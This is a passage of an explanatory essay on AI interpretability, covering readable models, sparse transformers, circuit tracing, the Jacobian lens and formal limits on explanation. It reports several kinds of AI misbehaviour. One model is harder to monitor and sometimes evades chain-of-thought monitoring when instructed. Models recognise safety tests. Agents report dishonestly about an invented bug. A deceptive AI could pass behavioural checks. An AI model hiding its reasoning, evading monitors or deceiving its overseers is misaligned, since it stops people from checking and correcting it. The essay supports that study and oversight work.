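Rudin says it is a myth that models must generally give up accuracy to be readable. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and one she had worked on won a prize. She also worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains by reading the models and correcting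 the data errors they noticed. The review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* found that simple logistic regression predicted reoffending about as well as random forests.

There is also evidence that readable models can perform worse than opaque ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors left by earlier ones, makes them less readable but greatly improves their performance. The more complex method also did slightly better in Bansak's analysis. Boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data too, so a bank that compares its points table only with a neural network is testing it against the weaker alternative.

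Developers can sometimes keep part of the benefit of boosting. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) limits each tree to two levels of questions, so that each path through a tree uses at most two facts. However many trees there are, their sum then reduces to

$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where $\mu$ is a starting value, each $f_j$ is a curve for one fact and each $f_{jk}$ is a chart for a pair of facts. The paper reports that these shallow models sometimes predict new cases better than deeper ones. Whether people can really read them depends on how many charts they have. A lender with twelve facts could have 12 curves and 66 charts, and a loan officer with ten minutes per client would not get through them all.

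The drawback of a readable model can be training time rather than accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets and found an "interpretability tax" in the form of longer training times for the methods that search hardest for a short model. Which method performs best also depends on the task and the data, so a bank's poor result with one readable method doesn't show that readable methods in general would perform poorly.

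On tabular data, replacing an opaque model with a readable one often loses almost no accuracy. Sometimes the loss is real, most likely when the opaque model uses boosted trees. General figures are no substitute for a test on the bank's own data.

### Images, speech and language

The columns of a table mean something before any learning starts, unlike the brightness of one pixel or one of the thousands of measurements in a second of recorded speech. A short rule about individual pixels or sound measurements would be useless. A network has to combine them into its own features, which people find hard to read. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images and that short lists of pixels make no sense.

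Rudin suggests making part of the network readable instead. In a *prototype network* for identifying birds, training selects typical parts of the training photos, such as the head or throat of a particular species. To classify a new photo, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and adds up the evidence for each species. A person can see that the network classified a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled those of known sparrows. These comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

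But the network also learns how to measure resemblance, and nobody can read that part. The person sees which throat matched but not what the two throats have in common. This can still be enough to catch a serious mistake. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. A doctor who saw that the best match was a printed label would know something was wrong.

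Open-ended language tasks are harder still. The same chatbot may have to translate a letter, correct a program and summarise a contract. Nobody has built a rule list or a points table that can do all this, so a developer who wants a readable alternative has to start from a neural network.

### Language models with most of their weights removed

The most thorough attempt comes from OpenAI. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) studied small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is in use, and a single artificial neuron may take part in many unrelated calculations. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest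 models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four neurons and similar parts to be active at once.

They trained the models on code in the programming language Python and gave them 20 simple tasks. One was to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

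The circuit for quotation marks has twelve parts and nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The network could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was frozen, but it did much worse when the circuit was removed.

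Another circuit shows what people gain by reading a model. The correct way to close a list depends on whether the list is inside another one. Gao and colleagues found that the network detects this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They realised that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and their tests confirmed this. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Someone who could only watch the outputs might have taken a long time to find this fault.

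Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits simpler and the model more capable, but they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a readable version of the most capable models, and hope at best to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

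The examples were also favourable. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. Later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used an automated method to check weights one at a time. The method could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. But the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so explaining each weight does not yet explain what the model does.

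A sparse model that can close quotation marks can't replace a chatbot, so it doesn't make a chatbot's opacity removable. But it shows that some of the opacity in small language models comes from how developers build them and not from the task. Gao and colleagues say better training methods and software could make sparse models more efficient, though not as efficient as dense ones. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, removing weights would not help, however much computing power developers used. Another approach is to analyse the network after training, which adds to what people know about it without changing its design.

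### Reasoning in words

Even if nobody can read the weights, developers can get a model to write some of its intermediate steps in a form people can read. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can hold results that the model needs later. A person or a second program can check this text for signs of mistakes or intended misconduct. The same work done in the network's internal numbers leaves no such record.

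*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has about forty authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), drawing on that paper and other research, describes how the opportunity could disappear. A developer might change what it rewards during training, so that the written text no longer reflects the reasoning in a form people can use. Or it might adopt a design in which the model reasons without putting its steps into words. According to research the paper cites, today's models have to write down their reasoning for hard enough tasks, which is why the text is informative. A model that could do more inside the network would have less need to write.

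The paper proposes measuring whether a reader can follow the text and whether the text covers the reasoning behind the answer. A text can pass only one of these tests, as when a tidy paragraph leaves out the decisive step or a complete record is written in private shorthand that most readers can't follow.

Written reasoning reveals much less than a readable model does. The rules in Daniel's list are the whole calculation, whereas a network still produces every word of its chain of thought by a calculation that nobody can follow, and the text may omit something that affected the answer. Written reasoning is useful because it is far better than having only the answer, and because developers get it from models good enough to sell.

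This record may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its latest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, says that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed in tests to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Gizmodo quotes the more detailed safety document as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, and The Stack reports that the decline held for most lengths of output.

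These tests measured what Astra could do when told to, not how often it hides anything in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. But monitoring is one way to check whether a model behaves as well as it seems to, so a decline in monitorability makes these good results somewhat harder to rely on. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

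The overview doesn't say what caused the decline. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing a word. The safety experts it interviewed feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

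A standard makes sense because this opacity is a design choice that a single company may find expensive to avoid. If internal reasoning makes a model faster or cheaper, a developer that gives it up may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers could make the choice easier to judge by publishing how much slower or less capable a model would be if it reasoned in words. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much a company gained by giving up a useful safeguard.

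### Measuring what would be lost

A designer can test whether a model's opacity is removable by replacing the opaque part with the best readable substitute and measuring how much worse the system does its real job. Often only part of the system has to be opaque. A bank might need a neural network to read handwritten forms but could still use a points table to make lending decisions. A clerk can check the network's reading against the form without knowing how the network works.

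The measurement has to suit the decision. Predictions of violent crime were 89% accurate, but predicting "no" for everybody would have been just as accurate. If a court uses the predictions as probabilities, the designer should check whether those probabilities are accurate. The test cases should also come from the place where people will use the system. Three rules that work in Broward County may work badly in Wisconsin, and so may COMPAS.

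A test on clean data can flatter a complicated model, because in real use somebody has to enter the data. Rudin points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If staff get 1% of them wrong, the chance that a defendant's form contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%.$$

For a rule list with three facts, the chance of an error is about 3%. Not every error would change the prediction, but a defendant who can read the rules is also more likely to notice one that does.

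A company that sells an opaque model has little reason to look hard for a readable one. Rudin considers banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. This would be hard to enforce, because a readable model might exist that nobody has found, and people could disagree about how to measure accuracy. She also proposes a milder rule that would make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A similar report from SCHUFA, comparing the accuracy of its old and new scores, would show what lenders lost by the change, if anything.

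Someone still has to decide whether a readable model is worth the loss in accuracy. If it is half a percentage point less accurate, a bank with a million applicants will make 5,000 more mistakes. The bank may be able to correct some of them, because applicants who can read the model will catch errors in their files. A hospital that uses a network to look for tumours can't expect patients to catch the ones it misses, so the same loss might be a good reason to keep the opaque model and spend the money on checking its results.

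## What stays unclear when everything is disclosed

Suppose a developer gives a leading independent expert everything it has on a language model with 100 billion weights: the code, the training data in the order the model received them, the logs of the training run, and the final weights. It also gives her enough computing power to run the model as often as she likes. If she still can't answer a question about the model, the reason must be something other than secrecy or a lack of skill that other experts have.

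### What the expert can and cannot answer

She can answer many questions. She can search the data for a particular book, check that the developer is selling the model it disclosed, and see in the logs when the error stopped falling. She can change one word of a question and see whether the answer changes. If a bank uses the model to assess loan applications, she can run a million invented ones through it and compare the results for men and women. She can even switch off a single artificial neuron and see what difference it makes.

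Even with everything disclosed, a reviewer can't say in ordinary words why the model gave one applicant a poor assessment, beyond listing changes that would have improved it. Nor can she say which documents taught the model to respond that way. She could leave out one document, train the model again and compare the results, but with a billion documents and one day per training run, testing every document this way would take about 2.7 million years. She also can't rule out that some question nobody has asked would produce a dangerous answer.

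Reading the weights would not help much. At one a second, without sleep, it would take her

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds}}{31{,}557{,}600 \text{ seconds per year}} \approx 3{,}170 \text{ years}.$$

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes the philosophers Beisbart and Räz, who say that humans cannot follow a deep network's calculations within a reasonable time, either in training or in use. This is surely right, but it shows only that nobody can follow the calculations one by one. Nobody could list the roughly 25 billion trillion molecules in a litre of air either, yet physicists understand very well what happens in a bicycle pump. They know, without following a single molecule, that halving the air's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure.

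Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so averages describe them well. But training gives different weights different functions, and an average over all of them could hide the few that matter for a given answer. The gas example shows that a system with a huge number of parts can be understood, but not that anything as simple as the gas law exists for neural networks.

### Whether networks have to learn in an opaque way

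In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that some opacity remains even with full access because of how networks learn. They use "learning opacity" more broadly than Søgaard does, to mean not understanding how the weights change during training or why surprising things happen along the way. One example is *grokking*, where a network suddenly starts getting new examples right long after it memorised its training examples. Developers can observe every step of this process and still struggle to explain it.

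Their argument compares training with natural systems such as the weather or an ecosystem, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Training is sensitive to the initial weights, involves feedback between the weights, and is sensitive to the training data.
2. Each of these properties makes training harder to understand, even for someone with full access.
3. Each is fundamental to how networks learn, so removing it would change how they learn.
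4. So some of the opacity may be irreducible.

In a system that is sensitive to its starting point, a small difference at the start can become a large one later. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n).$$

If the population starts at 0.51, it is about 0.53 after ten generations. If it starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996.

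A network starts with random weights drawn from a probability distribution that the developer chooses. Stein and Raidl are concerned more with this choice than with the exact numbers drawn. They cite Glorot and Bengio, who found that the choice of distribution could change a network's error rate on new cases by up to 12 percentage points. A bad choice can *saturate* neurons, so that their output hardly responds to changes in their input. For one common type of neuron, the output has a slope of about 0.79 at an input of 0.5, but only 0.00018 at an input of 5. Training changes a weight in proportion to this slope, so other things being equal, the saturated neuron's weights change about 4,300 times more slowly.

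Meteorologists struggle with this kind of sensitivity because they can't measure the present weather exactly. The expert does know the exact initial weights, and Stein and Raidl accept that she has a completely accurate description of the training. They think she lacks *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to foresee roughly what a choice will do without doing the whole calculation. Developers often have to find a distribution that works by trial and error.

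Feedback comes from *gradient descent*, the usual procedure for adjusting weights. The computer works out how the error $L$ would change if each weight $w_i$ were slightly larger, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \epsilon \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The right direction for one weight depends on the others. Take a toy model whose output is simply its two weights multiplied together. The correct output is 1, the error is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ and the step size is 0.1. Suppose $w_1$ is 0.5. If $w_2$ is 1, the output is too low and $w_1$ rises to 0.6. If $w_2$ is 2, the output is already correct and $w_1$ stays where it is. If $w_2$ is 3, $w_1$ falls to 0.2. Each change in $w_1$ also affects what happens to $w_2$ at the next step.

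In a real network, potentially every weight affects every other in this way. Researchers have struggled to find a useful formula for how the individual weights of a realistic network change, and Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be the reason. Without such a formula, researchers run experiments and generalise from the results. They tend to design experiments that favour the result they hope for, leave important concepts vague, and rely on statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some of their findings have failed to replicate. But better scientific practice could remove much of this opacity, and only the remainder could be due to feedback.

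A network needs some sensitivity to its training data, because without it the network would learn nothing. But the order of the data also matters, as it did for the perceptron whose output depended on which borrower came first. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy cases such as squares and circles, and its accuracy on new shapes depended on when they moved on to harder ones. Even a change too small to see can matter. When Koh and Liang made one to a single training image, it reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

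Stein and Raidl conclude that even experts often can't predict what a given set of training data, or a given ordering of it, will do. An explanation of training on one set of data may also fail on another, but they know of no study that has tested this.

### Irreducible for one method of learning

The third step of the argument is hard to dispute. Without feedback, each weight would change without regard to what the others were doing, and the network could not reliably correct its errors. The second step is weaker. The toy model has feedback, but anyone can follow it. The population formula is extremely sensitive, but mathematicians have an exact solution for it:

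$$x_n = \sin^2\!\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right).$$

Someone who knows the starting value exactly can calculate the tenth generation without working through the first nine. So these properties don't always prevent understanding. They may prevent it only when combined with enormous size, and Stein and Raidl don't separate the effect of size from the effect of these properties.

A developer who reuses the same data, software, hardware and *seed* (the number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices) can usually get the same weights again, apart from small rounding differences. But repeating a run doesn't explain its result, just as replaying a film of a coin toss doesn't explain why the coin landed on heads. A fixed seed does help the expert experiment, because she can change one thing at a time and know that it caused any difference. She would have to repeat the experiment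 with other seeds to find out whether the result was a fluke.

A coarser description often helps more. In a network whose neurons pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, each layer multiplies the squared size of the signal by about $\tfrac{1}{2}nv$ on average, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each neuron and $v$ is the variance (spread) of the initial weights. If $v = 1/n$, the squared size halves at every layer and falls to about a billionth of its original value after 30 layers. If $v = 2/n$, it stays about the same. Kaiming He and colleagues recommended $v = 2/n$ for this reason, and developers now use it widely.

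Stein and Raidl cite the same work as evidence of sensitivity, because He and colleagues showed that a network could learn from one distribution and fail with another that differed in a single number. But He and colleagues also worked out why, and gave developers a way to foresee the problem without following any individual weight. Similarly, Koh and Liang found their invisible change by calculating how training images influence predictions, which let them anticipate an effect they could not have foreseen by looking at the images. Experts still can't use either result to predict everything a network will learn, but they can use both to answer questions that once seemed to require trial and error.

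*Scaling laws* are another example. Over a wide range, a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers give it more weights, data and computing power. For the number of weights $N$, the relationship often looks roughly like

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \frac{a}{N^\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain however large the model became, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are numbers that developers estimate from smaller models. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, doubling the number of weights would reduce the error above $L_\infty$ by about 7%. A developer can therefore forecast the average error of a model it has not yet trained. But the law says nothing about why the finished model would turn down a particular loan.

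Stein and Raidl themselves say that finding the right level of detail might be a promising route, and they make an exception for models that developers design to be readable from the outset. So their argument could at most establish that some opacity is irreducible for networks that learn in this way, which is a much weaker claim than that it is irreducible for the task. For example, a bank that can use a points table instead of such a network can avoid that opacity.

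In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera make the broader claim that virtually every machine-learning system trained on a large dataset is opaque "in principle" in core respects, partly because it has set much of its own program without a person overseeing it. That lack of oversight explains why nobody understands the program when training ends, but not why nobody could find out later. They also count a system as opaque in principle when people don't "(yet)" know the mathematics behind it, but research might fill that gap.

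### Tracing the steps inside a trained model

Researchers can study a finished network even if they don't understand how it learned. They face the problem of *superposition*: a network may spread one concept over many neurons and use the same neuron for many concepts. Gao and colleagues tried to avoid this by training unusually sparse networks. Anthropic's researchers tried to deal with it in ordinary ones, using a method they introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Roughly, it works like this:

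1. They train a component called a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the layers of neurons in the original model. Only a few of its units are active at once, so each is more likely to stand for something people can recognise, such as a country.
2. They put it in place of those layers to make a *replacement model*, and give it a prompt.
3. They hold fixed the model's *attention patterns*, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word. The effects of the units on one another then simply add up.
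4. They draw an *attribution graph* of the units that led to the next word.
5. They alter the corresponding activity in the original model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how researchers used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the same prompt in three languages led to similar circuits. Comparing only the answers could have shown that they agreed, but not that the model had reached them in similar ways.

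The method covers only part of what a model does. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing* reports that the largest replacement model chose the same next word as the original for 50% of prompts. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's workings. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also says that the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps.

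Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here too, because a replacement model can choose the right word for the wrong reasons. The researchers therefore have to test their graphs on the original model. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, an outside replication, confirmed that the method can find interesting structure, but found hints that different tools of this kind might break the same mechanism into different parts. If two equally accurate tools gave the expert different lists of steps, she would need further evidence to choose between them.

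Researchers have also found that several common methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence by itself. The expert should first run the same method on a network of the same design with random weights and see whether the result looks just as convincing.

### Reading concepts the model does not write down

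A newer method is cheaper and gives a list of words instead of a graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, at every word. The lens measures how a small change in these numbers would affect what the model says at that point or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ at word $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ for those in the last layer at word $t'$, the researchers calculate

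$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \quad \text{over all } t' \ge t \text{ in 1,000 prompts.}$$

Researchers multiply the activations they want to read by $J_\ell$, then apply the model's own last step to get a ranked list of words. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, the list shows which words such activations tend to make the model produce in general, not only in the text at hand.

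Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers, and finally "seven". In another, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that stood for soccer with the part for rugby, the model answered "rugby". This replacement is better evidence than a plausible list of words because it shows that the activity affected the answer.

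The part of the model's activity that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in its activations, but it had a large effect on what the model could report. Gurnee and colleagues divided the activity for various concepts into the part the lens could read, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. The lens may therefore explain more than 10% of the model's behaviour.

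The lens is less informative about tasks the model does automatically. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the next word of a passage, and that word had to be an adjective, Claude supplied one, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens. Such words appeared only when they asked what part of speech should come next. The model must have used the grammar in both cases, but the lens showed it in only one.

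The lens has other gaps as well:

- It names concepts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries.
- A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't say how the concepts are related.
- The readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense either.
- Nobody can predict in general which tasks will use the part of the model that the lens can read.

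The lens has still revealed things that matter for safety. During some safety tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model recognised the test. Removing the activity behind these words could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the lens would be enough, because training might make a harmful behaviour so automatic that the lens never showed it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens the activity the lens shows to the thoughts people are aware of. The comparison is about what the activity does, and the researchers take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

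### Whether better tools would be reliable enough

Amodei hopes for much more from this research. He writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all *jailbreaks*, the tricks people use to get forbidden answers. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that such methods are unlikely to be highly reliable.

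Nanda was responding to an argument he used to accept, that developers should look inside a model because a very capable deceptive AI could give all the right answers in tests, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. He agrees that tests of a model's answers are deeply flawed, but thinks the methods for looking inside are just as flawed. Superposition hides some of what a model does, and the tools make errors. Proving that something is absent is also very hard. If the expert understood 99.9% of 100 billion weights, 100 million would remain, and a harmful mechanism might need far fewer. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks had only nine connections, though it was in an unusually sparse model.

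One reader replied that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part and leave out the rest. Another objected that existing explanations accounted for no more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they addressed. Someone with a background in neuroscience added that easy access to every neuron and unlimited experiments would not by themselves solve that field's basic problems. The expert has these advantages over a neuroscientist, but they have not been enough for her.

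Nanda still recommends looking inside models, in combination with other checks, because it may catch what they miss. Two checks that each missed one deceptive model in ten would together miss only one in 100 if they failed independently, but the second would add nothing if they always failed on the same models. But he doesn't expect any combination to be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, and suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

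Nanda says he isn't very confident in this forecast. New ways of training models could change the outcome, as could large numbers of AI systems doing the research. Still, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that his team has stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and now works on problems where it can test whether a method helps. Nanda mentions Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where a simple adjustment to the activations did better than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed him, calls the most ambitious version of the original project "probably dead".

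The Jacobian lens hasn't refuted Nanda, because its inventors don't claim high reliability for it. But the reliability people need depends on the question. To find out why a model keeps rejecting self-employed applicants, a bank needs a method that finds the cause and a test that confirms it, but not proof that the model contains nothing else of interest.

### Showing that a limit was only a lack of tools

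If a new method correctly answers an old question about the same model, the limit was only a lack of tools. To show that its answers are correct and not just convincing, the method should make predictions that people can check, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted from a circuit that long lists would cause mistakes. It should also find deliberately planted behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues tried their lens on a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". A stricter test would use readers who did not know what the model had learned to do.

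For learning opacity, the expert would have to forecast the outcome of a training run from its data and settings. If her forecasts held across different seeds and data orders, Stein and Raidl's sensitivities would no longer be an obstacle to answering that question.

Gurnee and colleagues have begun to explain the effects of training. They took 10,000 partly finished tasks, added questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on thoughtful answers. They then tested it, without any such questions, on 27 cases in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honest", and when the researchers removed the activity behind 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. That activity therefore accounted for most of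 the improvement. On a second test, training reduced a deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the activity for similar words raised it only to 0.23, so part of that improvement remains unexplained.

Accidents would provide a harder test. In the Crooked Timber post on opacity and reverse engineering, Eric Schliesser writes that investigators can often reconstruct the cause of a plane crash from flight recorders and wreckage, but that language models have no equivalent. One commenter wrote that, as far as anyone knows, no auditor could trace how a model produced its outputs. Schliesser replied that he didn't want to rule out future developments. If an investigator found and removed the internal cause of a failure, and failures of that kind stopped while the model otherwise worked as before, the commenter would be wrong, at least about that failure.

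No number of failed attempts could prove the reader right. That would require a mathematical proof covering every possible method, and the proof would apply only to the kind of network and question it specified.

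## What has been proved about the limits of explanation

A proof is the strongest ground for calling opacity fundamental, and philosophical arguments leave more room for doubt. Greif, for example, thinks some opacity is hard or impossible to remove because computers are universal. The same few basic operations can model the weather, a market or a brain, so the operations don't resemble what they model. This is true, but a person can understand a points table for scoring loan applicants even though the additions inside the processor don't resemble a borrower.

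To prove anything about explanations, one first has to define them exactly, and the definition determines how much the proof rules out.

### Too few short descriptions

The simplest proof is a counting argument. Suppose a bank's model takes ten yes-or-no facts about an applicant and answers yes or no. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations of facts, and a model can give either answer for each, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible models.

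Now suppose an explanation is a description of the model, in some fixed language, that takes up at most 500 bits, or about 70 characters of plain text. The number of such descriptions is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{500} = 2^{501} - 1.$$

Each description fits at most one model exactly. The share of models that have an exact description this short is therefore less than

$$\frac{2^{501}}{2^{1024}} = \frac{1}{2^{523}},$$

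which is less than one in $10^{157}$. A cleverer language would change which models get the short descriptions, but there would still be far too few to go round.

Allowing a few mistakes hardly helps. Fewer than $2^{479}$ models differ from a given one for at most 102 of the 1,024 applicants, or about 10%. Descriptions of up to 500 bits can therefore match fewer than $2^{501} \times 2^{479} = 2^{980}$ models with at most 102 mistakes, which is less than one in 17 trillion of the possible models. Allowing many mistakes helps more, but the resulting description may explain nothing. For example, a 500-bit description could list the model's answers for 499 applicants and use the last bit for the more common answer among the other 525. It would be right for at least 74% of applicants, whatever the model, but would not tell anyone why the model refused them.

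Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation significantly shorter than a model's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model, must disagree with the model on at least one input. If the explanation agreed everywhere, it would itself be a program for the model, and shorter than the shortest one. But that one input might never occur in practice, such as a loan application from a 12-year-old with a mortgage. Rao also claims that for nearly every random function, any description even a little shorter than the full table of answers is wrong in at least a quarter of cases. This can't be right, because a description could list three-quarters of the answers, use the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong in at most one case in eight.

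The main reply to the counting argument is that trained models are not random functions. If a model's answers were random, the bank could learn nothing about the other 24 from knowing 1,000 of them. Developers train models because borrowers follow patterns, and some of those patterns can be stated briefly. One of the $2^{1024}$ possible models is the one-line rule "Refuse anyone who has missed a payment and has no steady job". Rao proves that any model with a short program has an equally short exact explanation.

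That explanation may still be unreadable. The code, data and seed that produce a network describe it exactly, and can be much shorter than a list of its weights, but they don't explain its decisions. Also, no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. A bank can prove that its model has a short description by producing one, but it usually can't prove that none exists.

### Complicated answers need long explanations

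Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, avoid the problem of random functions by considering the task as well as the model. They prove that four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short enough for people to follow, and the explanation captures the model's behaviour completely.

For a question $x$ with the right answer $y$, let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives that answer. Let $|e|$ be the length in bits of a complete explanation of how the model responds to $x$, and let $C(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Then, apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term,

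$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + |e| \ge C(y \mid x).$$

Anyone who has the complete explanation knows how likely the model is to give each answer, so they can use a code with short code words for likely answers. An answer with a probability of 1/8, for example, takes about three bits. The explanation and the code word together determine the answer, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs it.

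Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a report, and no program shorter than 100,000 bits could produce the right report from the request. If the chatbot is good enough that the code word takes only 20,000 bits, a complete explanation of how it responds to this one request needs about 80,000 bits, or roughly four pages of text. The result also applies to what happens inside a model if we count its internal numbers as part of its output.

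For loan decisions, however, the inequality sets almost no limit on explanations. A tiny program can print "yes" or "no", so $C(y \mid x)$ is never more than a small constant, and a very short explanation satisfies the inequality. The proof applies to systems that write long texts or generate images, but it does not prevent a bank from explaining a refusal. Suzuki and Wang's conclusion that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete is too broad.

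They also accept that the limit would disappear if a short program could do the task well. They doubt that a short program could write good text, because no system did so before large language models, but they call this a hypothesis. Where the limit applies, they recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao similarly argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. A regulator can accept this and still restrict which models banks use for lending.

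### Finding the smallest reason for a decision

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to answer certain questions about a model's decision. One question is what the decision's smallest *sufficient reason* is, meaning the smallest set of facts about the case that settles the output whatever the other facts are.

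Suppose a bank gives 5 points for a steady job, 4 for having missed no payments, 2 for savings and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 8 points. An applicant who meets all four criteria is approved with 12 points. Her job and payment record are a sufficient reason for the approval, because they earn her 9 points even if she has no savings or home. No single fact is enough. To find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a linear model like this one, a computer can rank the facts by how much they helped and add them in that order until they guarantee the decision. It could do this almost instantly with 1,000 facts.

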